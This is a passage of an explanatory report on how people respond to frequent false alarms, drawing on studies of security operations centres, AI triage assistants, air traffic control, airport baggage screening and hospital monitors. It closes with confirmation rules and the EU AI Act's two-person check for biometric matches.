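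Checking an alert can be slow even when the decision is easy. Two researchers worked as first-line analysts at a large American university for the study *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026). They spent much of each shift copying details from one program to another and waiting for results, and only a small part of it judging whether alerts were real.

### What counts as a false alarm

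Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, report that analysts use "false alarm" only for alerts with no real security event behind them, and call alerts set off by real but harmless events "benign triggers". For example, a company's scheduled scan for weaknesses in its own machines can set off an alert, because attackers scan networks too. This is a benign trigger because the rule was meant to detect scans and it detected one. It would also be a false alarm if the term covered every alert without a danger behind it.

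The choice of definition can greatly change the reported rate. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues classified 14.4 million alerts from an American supercomputing centre between December 2020 and July 2022. Benign triggers caused 49% of the alerts, failed attacks caused 27%, and successful attacks caused about 0.01% (1,114 alerts). The researchers could not determine the cause of the other 24%. The table applies three definitions to these figures.

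| What counts as a false alert | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|
| Anything except a successful attack | 99.99% |
| Any alert that harmless activity caused | 49% to 73% |
| Only alerts in which the rule misread the activity | At most 24% |

The first figure is accurate only if none of the unexplained alerts came from an undetected break-in. Each definition suits a different purpose. An analyst deciding whether to wake a colleague may regard an alert about a failed password guess as noise, while an engineer testing the detection rule would count it as a correct detection.

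The figures also depend on what is counted. Three successful attacks in the period produced 1,114 alerts, 1,101 of them from one attack. The monitoring tool merged many scanning alerts into summaries. When Yang and colleagues counted each scanned machine separately, the total rose from 14.4 million to 49.5 million.

The 99% in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' paper is one analyst's estimate of the share of the centre's alerts that were false positives. The analyst said that staff still had to look at them, and the researchers concluded that most were benign triggers. Another estimate was similar, at one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, but a third estimate of false positives was far lower, with 50 legitimate alerts in every 200.

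In the researchers' survey, 14 of 20 security staff (70%) agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives. That percentage is the share of respondents who agreed, not the share of alerts that were false.

### What analysts know that the tools do not

After the survey, Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed 21 people at seven operations centres, most of them in Britain. The interviewees often recognised harmless alerts from their knowledge of the organisation. At one centre, a surge of unusual traffic puzzled both the analysts and the networking team beside them until the analysts learned that someone had installed a new security tool without telling them. Another team investigated heavy traffic between a customer and an outside company, then discovered that the customer had just bought that company. Another customer sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table". The name is also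 a command for deleting data, so every sale set off an alert about an attack on the database.

Like the timetable in the mail-plane example, this knowledge is real evidence that the detection software lacks, but it is often incomplete. Yang and colleagues found 384 internal machines that had set off scanning alerts for no obvious reason. Some were legitimate scanners that other departments had not properly told the security team about. The most persistent apparent attacker in their data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up as a test and never documented.

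The analysts whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed also judged an alert by its source. They began with the tools they considered reliable and had little respect for alerts that came without a reason. They had more confidence in alerts that combined several sources. As with two radars, combining sources helps only to the extent that they are independent. A badly written rule in one tool can also cause errors in the software that combines its alerts with others.

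Analysts' decisions do not always show what they believe. Some analysts at outside companies passed many doubtful alerts to their customers because they feared fines or looking incompetent. But some centres judge analysts by how many cases they close, which gives them a reason to dismiss alerts quickly. An analyst could therefore escalate an alert she thinks is false or close one she has barely examined.

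### Whether false alerts are a serious problem

Kokulu and colleagues interviewed 18 analysts and managers, 15 of whom said that false positives were not a major issue, whereas most researchers describe false alerts as one of the main burdens of this work. The paper's introduction says that none of the 18 considered them a major issue, but its table of complaints lists one analyst and two managers who complained of a high rate. Far more interviewees complained that they could not see what was on their own networks, including 71% of the analysts who discussed this problem.

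The two sets of interviews conflict less than they seem to. In their survey, Alahmadi and colleagues asked whether false positives were frequent, whereas Kokulu and colleagues were looking for problems that hampered a centre's work. False alerts that analysts recognise in seconds can be frequent without being much of a problem. Some of the people who told Kokulu and colleagues that false positives were no trouble may also not have counted benign triggers as false positives.

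They may also have had fewer false alerts, since they all corrected their rules by hand when they found one. One manager said he could eliminate every false positive but would then miss some real attacks. A centre with few complaints may have good rules, or it may have silenced the alerts it most needs. Interviews cannot distinguish these cases, because they record what staff think of their alerts, not how often staff judge them correctly.

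### Right decisions with wrong reasons

For *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese gave six cases to 12 full-time analysts at an operations centre in German-speaking Europe in April 2025. The cases came from the centre's own network a few weeks earlier, and the researchers had confirmed their causes from incident records and a database of the organisation's equipment. The analysts worked alone for 30 minutes with their usual tools, and had to decide whether each case was a true or false alarm and write down why.

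| Case | Researchers' classification | Correct decisions, out of 12 | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled scan for weaknesses | False | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' traffic that a firewall rule allowed | False | 11 | 1 |
| Computer trying to contact a server that controls malware | True | 9 | 5 |
| Windows checking its internet connection | False | 9 | 2 |
| Wi-Fi device resending data on an unstable network | False | 9 | 3 |
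| Malicious script on a computer | True | 10 | 4 |

The analysts made the correct decision 60 times out of 72, or 83%. They explained 57 of those decisions, and the researchers accepted 22 of the explanations, or 39%. (The individual cases add up to 23, which would make it 40%.)

The 83% score is less impressive given that four of the six cases were false alarms, so an analyst who dismissed all six would have scored 67%. At the supercomputing centre, where only 0.01% of alerts came from successful attacks, dismissing every alert would have been right almost every time but would have missed every break-in.

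Three of the 12 failures were blank answers. Of the nine wrong decisions, four dismissed a real threat and five accepted a false alarm. There were fewer real threats than false alarms, so the error rate was higher for real threats (17% of answers) than for false alarms (11%). Nine errors are too few to show that analysts tend to disbelieve alerts.

Some of the errors may reflect disagreement about what a true alarm is. Security software had already blocked both real threats, and one analyst justified an answer by saying that the system had prevented the action, so everything was fine. But a computer that tries to contact a malware control server may still be infected after a filter blocks the connection. The researchers themselves classify the Windows case as a false alarm, but a footnote calls it "a true alarm" because that machine should never have sent such traffic. They may mean that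 the rule fired correctly on harmless activity. If they mean that the alert revealed a real problem, the analysts' score falls from 83% to 75%.

The 39% probably understates how many analysts had a good reason in mind. The researchers rejected wrong explanations and vague ones, such as answers that only repeated the alert's name. The analysts had about five minutes per case, and Moosmann and colleagues concede that some may have known the reason but expressed it badly. Judging the answers was also partly subjective. The three reviewers agreed on 82% of them before discussing the rest.

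Still, poor writing cannot explain the differences in the analysts' methods. The three best performers compared several parts of the logs, checked the equipment database and looked for related events. One of the three worst finished in 18 minutes and was very confident, but had not looked at the details of the alerts. Neither confidence nor experience reliably predicted the quality of an explanation. Many participants complained of missing information, although nearly all of it was available in the logs or the database.

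A wrong reason can matter even when the decision is right. Eleven analysts correctly judged the developers' traffic harmless, but only one adequately explained why. Some confirmed that they had decided because it felt normal. The traffic might feel equally normal if an intruder took over a developer's computer and used it to contact an unfamiliar server. An analyst who checked whether the firewall rule covered that server might notice the difference.

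A correct decision about a familiar alert is weak evidence that an analyst would judge an unfamiliar one correctly. An analyst who closes every alert of some type because "it's always the developers" will nearly always be right, but a real attack will look like the rest to her. When a type of alert is new to her, she has no such history and must work out what caused it.

People who have seen thousands of cases can recognise a pattern correctly without being able to describe it, and analysts do not have time to write a long explanation of every alert. But this intuition depends on learning which past judgements were wrong, and an analyst who closes a real alert may not find out for months. Moosmann and colleagues used only alerts from the analysts' everyday work, so they did not test whether the analysts who explained familiar alerts well would also do better with unfamiliar ones.

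### Alerts that came in time

In 2013, criminals broke into the network of Target, an American retailer, and stole 40 million payment card numbers. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that Target had installed a $1.6 million detection system months earlier. The system detected the criminals' malware. Analysts in Bangalore noticed the alert and escalated it to the company's main operations centre in Minneapolis, where the staff did nothing. The system could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security team had switched that function off.

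First-line triage worked in this case, and the failure came after a person had already supported the automated alert. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been sceptical of the new system, while Kokulu and colleagues say the reasons for the failure are unknown. It would help to know how many other alerts the Bangalore team had escalated that month and how many of them were real. If nearly all had been false, the Minneapolis team had some reason for doubt, but that would hardly justify skipping a quick check.

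According to Alahmadi and colleagues, most cybersecurity operations centres avoid automatic responses, such as deletion, because a false alert could disrupt the business. This makes the analyst's response more important, since nothing else will stop an attack.

A slow response can do as much harm as disbelief. At the supercomputing centre, an attacker broke into a database server early one morning in November 2021. The break-in set off no alert, but the attacker soon used the server to scan other machines, and the first alert came at 3:44 a.m. By the time an analyst recognised the attack and cut off the server at 7:11, there had been 1,101 alerts. They should have stood out, because a machine on that network averaged only 0.14 alerts in four hours. But it's possible that nobody had looked at them yet, so the delay doesn't show that anyone dismissed them.

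The centre operated around the clock, with fewer staff at night. Yang and colleagues found that more attacks began outside working hours, but staff discovered most of them during the day, especially between eight and ten in the morning. Even after automatic blocking, about 13,800 alerts a day remained for a team of nine, or roughly 1,500 each if everyone worked every day. With so many alerts, analysts must first decide which ones to look at, and many get no careful judgement.

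The network monitoring tool also produced no relevant alert for four of 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. Users reported two of those four, and other people or tools revealed the rest.

### Language-model assistants

Many analysts now use language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to gather and explain evidence. These models could help with the weaknesses that Moosmann and colleagues found by searching several sources quickly and writing a clear explanation. They could also produce a wrong explanation that an overworked analyst accepts.

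At the university, Banstola and colleagues built an assistant that reads an alert, searches the logs and other sources, and drafts a report. It cannot change anything on the network, and the analyst decides how to close the case. For four months, experienced analysts could use it on real alerts. When they did, they reused some of its output in their closing reports in more than 90% of cases. The researchers estimate that the most frequent users saved 30 to 50% of their time, but they based this on a comparison of measured times with analysts' own estimates of how long the work took by hand.

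An analyst could copy the assistant's evidence and still overrule its verdict, so reuse does not show that she agreed with its conclusion. Nor does it show that the assistant was right. Banstola and colleagues think that analysts adopted the assistant mainly because they could easily verify its work. It presented evidence in the format they already used and added screenshots of the pages it had consulted. This makes its work quicker to check, but an analyst who checks only the evidence the assistant selected will miss what it left out.

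Banstola and colleagues describe an experiment by Kramer and colleagues with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that a model wrote alone often contained factual errors or left out critical details. Summaries that analysts wrote with the model's help took less effort and were easier to read. An analyst may notice a factual error if it conflicts with something she knows, but she can't notice an omission this way.

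Some analysts make the decision themselves and use the model only to help them understand what they are looking at. Singh and colleagues examined 3,090 queries from 45 analysts over ten months and found that most were of this kind. Using the model this way reduces the risk of automation bias but does not remove it. If the model wrongly explains that a command is harmless, the analyst may reach the wrong decision while believing that it is entirely her own.

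*A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) gives one of the few accounts of analysts overriding an AI assistant. Analysts in a simulated centre used an assistant called CyberAlly, and false positives fell from 70% to 35%. The analysts checked its decisions at first, then let it act under supervision as they came to trust it. They reversed some mistaken blocks. A wrong block is relatively easy to catch because it stops someone's work, but a wrongly dismissed alert is harder to notice because its only visible effect is a shorter queue.

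Security staff have noticed the danger of relying too much on language models. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations who had used the models. Most valued them for routine work such as writing reports but rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. As they handed over more work, they worried less about false alerts and more about attacks they might miss through over-reliance. The interviewers had included over-reliance in a list of risks to assess, so the interviews are better evidence that staff take the danger seriously than that it was their main concern.

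Having a person review every alert can let more attacks through. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) uses a mathematical model in which analysts judge alerts correctly 90% of the time. When they have time to review only 12% of alerts, 12.6% of harmless events lead to action and 2.9% of attacks get through. When they review every alert, only 0.7% of harmless events lead to action, but 11.5% of attacks get through. The additional missed attacks are ones that the machine detected and a person then dismissed. These figures depend on the assumed 90% accuracy, and analysts in Moosmann and colleagues' study correctly identified real threats in only 19 of 24 attempts (79%).

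*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the research, concludes that the evidence does not yet support leaving critical security decisions entirely to AI. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that there have been few experiments on how signals shown with an AI assistant's advice, such as a confidence score, affect analysts' decisions. A centre could collect some of this evidence itself by mixing old alerts with known causes into the queue and asking analysts for a verdict before and after they read the assistant's report. Comparing the two verdicts would show how often analysts corrected a mistake after reading the report and how often they abandoned a correct decision.

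## Records from air traffic control, airport screening and hospitals

Air traffic controllers, airport screeners and hospital nurses work for years with alarms that are often false, and they know that ignoring a true one could kill someone. If the cry-wolf effect found in laboratories is strong enough to matter at work, records of how they respond to alarms should show it.

### Conflicts that controllers already see

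A conflict alert warns an air traffic controller that two aircraft are about to come closer together than the rules allow. Software predicts this from their flight paths and marks both aircraft on the radar display. In 2006 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked for a study of these alerts after accidents in which controllers seemed not to have seen or heard them, according to UXPA Magazine's *Safer Skies*.

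*False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) analysed 495 alerts at centres that control aircraft between airports. Overall, 45% were false, and the rate ranged from 28% to 58%. The conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, covers five facilities and reports 497 alerts, 47% of them false. The researchers used radar tracks and counted a change in an aircraft's path as a response.

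Centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but this alone does not show a cry-wolf effect, because a controller has no reason to turn an aircraft when the alert is false. Suppose controllers at two centres answer 90% of true alerts and 10% of false ones. If 28% of alerts are false at the first centre and 58% at the second, controllers will leave 32% of all alerts unanswered at the first and 56% at the second, although they behave in the same way. A cry-wolf effect would appear in responses to true alerts, and Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that controllers at the centres with more false alerts missed more true alerts or responded to them later.

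In the laboratory, by contrast, student pilots complied less with a cockpit traffic alert when Wickens and Colcombe made it more prone to false alarms. Much of the difference is probably because the controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert appeared. They no longer needed the alert by then, so their trust in it had little effect on what they did.

*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), which the FAA requested, compared voice recordings with 607 conflict alerts from 5 centres and 17 facilities at or near airports. When controllers responded to an aircraft in a conflict, they did so before the alert 67% of the time.

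Controllers at the five centres did not respond to 62% of the alerts, many of which needed no response. About half the aircraft involved were in a special category, such as military aircraft in their own airspace or training flights with manoeuvres agreed in advance. Nearly a third of the alerts at the centres lasted 12 seconds or less, too short for a controller to notice the alert, speak to the pilot and see the aircraft turn.

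When controllers had not acted before an alert, they took a median of 78 seconds after it to warn a pilot about the other aircraft and 88 seconds to give an instruction such as a turn. Allendoerfer and colleagues think the controllers were waiting to see how the situation developed, though in a laboratory such delays would look like distrust.

Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that up to 87% of conflict alerts at the centres gave controllers no useful information, and wanted the FAA to make reducing such alerts a top priority. Wickens and colleagues, however, saw no need to change the software's algorithms substantially.

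The 87% is weaker evidence than it seems. It combines the 62% of alerts that got no response with the two-thirds of the remaining alerts that came after the controller had already acted. An unanswered alert therefore counts as useless if no error followed, even if the controller overlooked a real conflict and was lucky, so the figure can't be used to tell whether controllers overlook real conflicts. Allendoerfer and colleagues also warn that useless alerts may desensitise controllers, but they base this on research in other fields.

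The evidence against a cry-wolf effect has limits too. None of the 1,573 conflict alerts in the FAA's larger sample led to an operational error, in which a controller lets aircraft come too close. But a sample of that size could easily contain no errors even if 1 alert in 2,000 led to one. The two studies may also have used some of the same recordings, since both covered five centres and Wickens commented on the FAA's analysis. Five centres are also too few to compare reliably with one another.

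More worryingly, Wickens and colleagues found that when conflicts were hard to visualise, controllers were more inclined to wait for an alert (reliance) but less inclined to follow it when it came (compliance). Most conflicts are easier to visualise, so an average over all of them could hide a cry-wolf effect in these few.

*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts recorded over 11 months in the upper airspace of West Africa. According to the paper, frequent false alerts might still cause a cry-wolf effect if they sound the same as a system's other alarms. The controllers there had other tools for anticipating conflicts, so they may often have known about a conflict before the alert.

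### Bags that screeners clear

Airport screeners look at X-ray images of bags, and at some airports software draws a red frame around anything that might be an explosive. In some countries the screener then decides whether to clear the bag or send it for a search. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human-machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 professional screeners on a simulation of this task.

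The table compares the three simulated machines. Its figures come from *Science & Security* (2021), the newsletter of CASRA, the Swiss research centre that ran the experiment.

| Machine | Explosives it flagged | Harmless bags it flagged | Alarms that were true | Alarms that screeners dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of airports at the time | 86% | 20% | about 30% | 72% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | about 50% | 52% |
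| Active for only a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | about 30% | 68% |

Screeners dismissed about the same share of alarms from the first and third machines. The first machine gave far more alarms, but the two machines had the same share of true alarms. This suggests that the number of alarms affected screeners' responses much less than how believable the alarms were.

In each case, the share of alarms the screeners accepted roughly matched the share that were true. This looks like the probability matching that Bliss found among students, but a perfect screener, who accepted every true alarm and dismissed every false one, would produce the same figures. The screeners accepted true alarms more often than false ones, so they weren't choosing at random, but with the first machine they dismissed about half of the true alarms for bare explosives.

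A bare explosive has no detonator, wires or power source, and on an X-ray it often looks like a harmless lump of organic material. A passenger could add the missing parts after the checkpoint. Screeners train on complete bombs, and they found 79% to 88% of them with every machine, even the one that flagged only 21%. With bare explosives, they had little evidence of their own and were less confident, yet they still overruled the machine. Screeners using the machine found fewer bare explosives than it would have found alone.

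Screeners are therefore most likely to dismiss a true alarm when the threat doesn't look like one they know. They did not simply rely more on the machine where their own detection was weaker. In earlier experiments at two international airports, the software helped screeners in their first year find more bombs of both kinds, while experienced screeners improved only at finding bare explosives.

Dismissing alarms prevented many unnecessary searches. If screeners had accepted every alarm from the first machine, a fifth of harmless bags would have needed a search. But they cleared most of the false alarms, so the final rate of unnecessary searches was only slightly higher than without a machine.

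Alarms at a real checkpoint are much less likely to be true than those in the experiment. The error rates in the table imply that about 9% of the bags in the experiment contained explosives. CASRA estimates that 1 to 2% do at airports, and nearly all of those are fakes, such as images that software inserts into the display or dummy bombs that testers carry. At that rate, only about 4 to 8% of the first machine's alarms would be true. If screeners respond to the share of true alarms as they did in the experiment, they would dismiss even more alarms at work, unless the real danger made them more careful.

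Besides raising false alarms, screening software can mislead screeners by marking the wrong place. Later work at CASRA found that screeners missed more knives when the software put a frame around another part of the same image.

### What hospital monitors report

A patient monitor gives an alarm when a measurement such as heart rate passes a set limit, when it detects an abnormal heart rhythm, or when a sensor comes loose. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm in five adult intensive-care units at a San Francisco hospital for 31 days. The monitors gave 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per occupied bed per day. A nurse looking after two patients would hear one about every four minutes.

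The researchers, including four nurse scientists trained for the task, compared 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms with the recorded signals.

| Alarm | Number | False |
|---|---|---|
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular fibrillation (a chaotic rhythm that pumps no blood) | 158 | 32% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (a fast rhythm from the lower chambers) | 3,861 | 87% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (a milder form) | 4,361 | 95% |
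| Pause of three seconds | 2,239 | 88% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (a very slow rhythm) | 1,260 | 97% |
| All six | 12,671 | 89% |

One patient produced 5,725 of these alarms because most of the electrodes picked up only a weak signal. Even if all of those were false, about 80% of the remaining alarms were also false, so this patient does not explain the high overall rate of false alarms.

A true alarm may still need no action. Drew and colleagues counted 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, excluding one patient whose implanted device was already stopping each attack. In only 12 of these did the abnormal rhythm last 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. All 12 episodes were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died, including three with do-not-resuscitate orders. Excluding the same patient, monitors gave about 3,500 true and false alarms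 for this rhythm, so roughly 1 in 300 was an emergency of this kind.

Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded to them. They cite a 2010 death after which no one on the unit recalled hearing the patient's repeated low heart-rate alarms. Federal investigators took this as a sign of alarm fatigue, but the case doesn't show whether fewer alarms would have saved the patient.

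### Whether more alarms make nurses slower

For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital* (2015), Christopher Bonafide, a paediatrician in Philadelphia, and his colleagues filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours and timed how long each took to reach a patient after an alarm. About 87% of patient alarms in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward needed no response. The more of these alarms a nurse had been exposed to in the previous two hours, the longer she took to respond to the next alarm.

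Alarm fatigue could explain why nurses respond more slowly when there are more alarms, but so could a heavier workload. Very sick patients set off more alarms and also take up more of a nurse's time, so a nurse may be slow to respond because she is changing another patient's drip. Suppose nurses respond in three minutes when they are free and eight when they are busy, regardless of how many alarms they have heard. If they are busy in 20% of the hours with few alarms and 80% of the hours with many, their average response time will rise from four minutes to seven when there are many alarms, even though fatigue has no effect.

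Bonafide and colleagues took more of these conditions into account in a larger study, *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms in a Children's Hospital* (2017). They filmed 38 nurses for 551 hours and recorded 11,745 alarms, of which 50 needed action. This time they found no association between response time and the number of recent alarms that had needed no action.

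Other conditions did affect how quickly nurses responded. The typical response took about 10 minutes, but nurses with a single patient took 3.5. Nurses took about 12 minutes when a family member was at the bedside and 6 when no family member was there, presumably because they expected a relative to call for help. They responded about twice as fast if the patient had already had an alarm that needed action, and in little more than a minute if the alarm indicated a lethal heart rhythm. Like the controllers, these nurses seem to have been judging which alarms were likely to matter.

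The second study weakens the case for alarm fatigue but does not refute it. Nurses' response times rose by about 15% with each hour of a shift, from 6 minutes in the second hour to 14 in the eighth. Ordinary tiredness could explain this, but so could the alarms that had built up since the shift began, which a count of alarms in the previous two hours would largely miss. If those alarms contributed, adjusting for the hour of the shift could remove part of the effect the researchers were looking for.

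Workload does not always explain why people respond to a smaller share of alerts as alerts become more frequent. Ancker and colleagues found that doctors accepted fewer computer reminders as the number per visit rose, regardless of how many patients they saw. But a doctor can dismiss a reminder without leaving her chair, so a heavy workload may affect her response less than it affects a nurse's.

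Without video, it is hard to know how staff responded to an alarm. At one neonatal unit, the monitor's log showed that two-thirds of the lower-priority oxygen alarms had stopped without anyone silencing them. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* explains that the log didn't show whether a nurse had turned up the oxygen or the baby had recovered unaided. In a Kenyan newborn unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* found that 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less. Many would have ended before a nurse could reach the cot.

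Observers can also mistake good judgement for neglect. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that intensive-care nurses initially responded ineffectively to 61% of alarms, but ineffective responses included silencing an alarm or ignoring it without investigating the cause. A nurse might be right to silence or ignore an alarm if she could see that her patient was brushing his teeth, which can imitate a dangerous heart rhythm.

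Questionnaires avoid this problem by asking nurses how fatigued they feel. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* surveyed 70 nurses at a German hospital in 2024 and found no significant difference in alarm-fatigue scores between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. If fatigue grew steadily with exposure, the nurses who worked more days should have scored higher. However, the sample was small, and nurses who struggle most with the alarms may cut their hours. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers generally accept that more alarms cause more fatigue but lack evidence of how strong the relationship is.

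### Why the results differ

The clearest difference between these jobs is what the operator knows without the alarm. A controller sees the traffic continuously and knows what she has told each pilot to do. A screener has the X-ray image, which shows a bomb with wires well but a bare explosive poorly. A nurse in another patient's room may have only the sound of the alarm. False alarms should do least harm to operators who would have found most of the dangers anyway, and the air-traffic records fit this. Operators also overruled the machine more when they could see less for themselves, as with bare explosives and conflicts that were hard to visualise, which fits the same explanation.

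The effort of checking an alert varies just as much. A controller only has to look at two marked aircraft, while a nurse has to walk to the bedside, where the screen may not show whether the alarm is false. The monitors in San Francisco recorded seven views of the heart's electrical signal but displayed two. In 8 of the 51 false alarms for ventricular fibrillation, only one of the seven views was clean enough to reveal the mistake. Drew and colleagues say that this view was often not displayed, so the nurse would have had to print the other five to find it.

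Accountability may also help explain the controllers' results. The FAA keeps recordings of their radar and radio, and Allendoerfer and colleagues report that controllers hesitate even to switch off a useless alert in case someone blames them for a later error. Screeners face regular tests with fake bombs. On a hospital ward, several people may hear the same alarm, and each can assume someone else will respond. But none of these studies varied accountability, and the laboratory evidence on it is mixed, so its importance here is a guess.

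The effect of the number of alarms is harder to separate from the effect of the share that are false, because the units with the most alarms usually have the most false ones. The screening experiment partly separated them and found that the share mattered more. That may not be true of a ward where an alarm sounds every few minutes for 12 hours, because a nurse can stop noticing alarms, while a screener looks at one image at a time and has to decide about each alarm.

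Confounding can hide a cry-wolf effect as well as imitate one. Crowded airspace probably produces more false alerts, and a centre that controls it may also have more experienced staff. Their skill could offset any harm from the false alerts, so that a comparison between centres would show no cry-wolf effect.

An experiment on working wards could settle much of this. Researchers could change the alarm limits in randomly chosen weeks and compare how fast nurses reached patients who really needed them. But such patients are rare. The five San Francisco units had 12 sustained attacks of ventricular tachycardia in a month, so recording 100, or about 50 under each setting, would take more than eight months.

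## Confirmation rules and other remedies

Better sensors and alarm limits can reduce false alarms but never remove them all, so organisations also try to control what people do after an alert. Some require confirmation before anyone acts. Others change the display, the operator's training or the point at which the operator sees the machine's answer. Governments have put some of these remedies into law and military policy, but mostly not the ones with the best support from psychologists' experiments.

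### Four kinds of confirmation

A confirmation rule can require a second sensor, a second person, an extra step by the same person, or a delay. Each makes it harder to act on an alert, which can reduce commission errors but can also cause operators to fail to respond in time to more real threats.

| Requirement | Errors it can prevent | Errors it can add | When it achieves little |
|---|---|---|---|
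| Second sensor | Responses to false alarms that only one sensor gives | Missed threats that only one sensor can detect | Both sensors share a fault or feed the same software |
| Second person | Misreadings and hasty judgements by the first person | True alerts that either person wrongly rejects; late responses while the second person catches up | The second person relies on the first or on the same wrong label |
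| Extra step, such as an "Are you sure?" button | Slips, such as pressing the wrong key | A few seconds' delay | The answer is nearly always "yes", so pressing the button becomes a habit |
| Delay | Responses to alerts that later data would disprove | Missed deadlines | No new evidence arrives during the wait |

The time available limits the choice of remedy. If it takes 90 seconds to consult a colleague by phone, the radar operator on the mail-plane route can make the call and still have half of her three minutes. The air-base commander has under a minute, which is too short for the call. A rule for such cases needs to specify what the operator should do by default if time runs out before confirmation arrives. Holding fire lets some real attackers through. In its 1991 training manual, the Navy told crews to assume an enemy, which endangers any friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

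Most confirmation rules apply to acting on an alert but not to dismissing it. A radar operator might need a supervisor's agreement to send up fighters but be free to decide alone that the contact is a mail plane. This imbalance makes sense when the response is irreversible, but less so when it is minor and easy to undo, such as starting the bombers' engines during the false missile warning of June 1980.

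A rule about confirming alerts would also not restrain the air-base commander, because the display labels the contact "civil" and there is no alert to confirm. The Vincennes crew were in a similar position, since their belief in an F-14 did not come from a "hostile" classification by Aegis. To prevent that kind of mistake, the rule has to require confirmation before firing, whatever the reason for firing.

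### Two reviewers

Suppose two people must both approve an alert before anyone acts, and each mistakenly approves 10% of wrong alerts. If their errors are independent, both will approve the same wrong alert 1% of the time (0.10 × 0.10), so 10 out of 1,000 wrong alerts get through. If the second person copies the first, 100 get through, the same as with one reviewer. If the second approves half of the wrong alerts that the first approved, 50 get through.

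Reviewers can make the same error without speaking to each other, because they may see the same misleading output. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 experiments, describes a study by Bond and colleagues in which 30 doctors read electrocardiograms, the traces of a heart's electrical activity. When an automated diagnosis was wrong, the accuracy of doctors training in cardiology fell from 85% to 42%, and that of the other doctors from 86% to 27%. Even if two of those other doctors erred independently after seeing the wrong diagnosis, they would both misread the same trace about 53% of the time.

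As with two detectors, two reviewers also block more true alerts when they judge independently. If each wrongly rejects 5% of true alerts, two independent reviewers will together block almost 10%, while a second reviewer who copies the first will block no more than the first would alone.

Reviewers may also check less carefully because they know someone else is checking. If this doubles each person's rate of missed errors from 10% to 20%, and the second reviewer misses half of what the first missed, 10% of wrong alerts get through, the same as with one reviewer working alone. This worry seems realistic, because pairs of students in Skitka's study made about as many errors as individuals.

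Having many people approve a decision can help very little if they all depend on one system, as the British Post Office scandal shows. Kahn and colleagues (2024) cite the scandal as a case of automation bias. Faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local post offices. A prosecution normally involves several people, but these people trusted the software's figures even though it was unlikely that hundreds of postmasters had turned to theft.

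The obvious way to make two reviewers more independent is to show the second one the underlying evidence before the first one's verdict, and if possible before the machine's label. This takes longer, and the second reviewer needs access to the evidence and enough skill to interpret it.

### The European rule for biometric matches

The European Union's AI Act makes both awareness of automation bias and checks by two people legal duties. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. The article covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category for AI that could seriously affect health, safety or basic rights. Developers must supply these systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias.

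Making operators aware of automation bias is a modest goal, since Skitka's students still followed many wrong instructions after learning about it. A developer can explain overreliance in a manual or on a screen, but has little control over how many alerts a customer assigns each employee to check.

The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. According to the recital, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the rule exists because a wrong match can have significant consequences for the person identified. The recital also allows one of the two people to be the system's operator, and suggests that automatic logs of the two checks could be enough. Such a log would show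 that two people approved the match, but not whether the second looked at the faces before seeing the first one's answer.

EU or national law can waive the two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. Police and border forces are among the most likely users of watchlists, so this exception could be important. The check also applies only to matches, so nobody has to review the result when the software fails to recognise a wanted person.

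No one can study how well the rule works until it takes effect. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start of the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists biometrics among the postponed fields. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover the radar operator or the air-base commander.

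### Military policy

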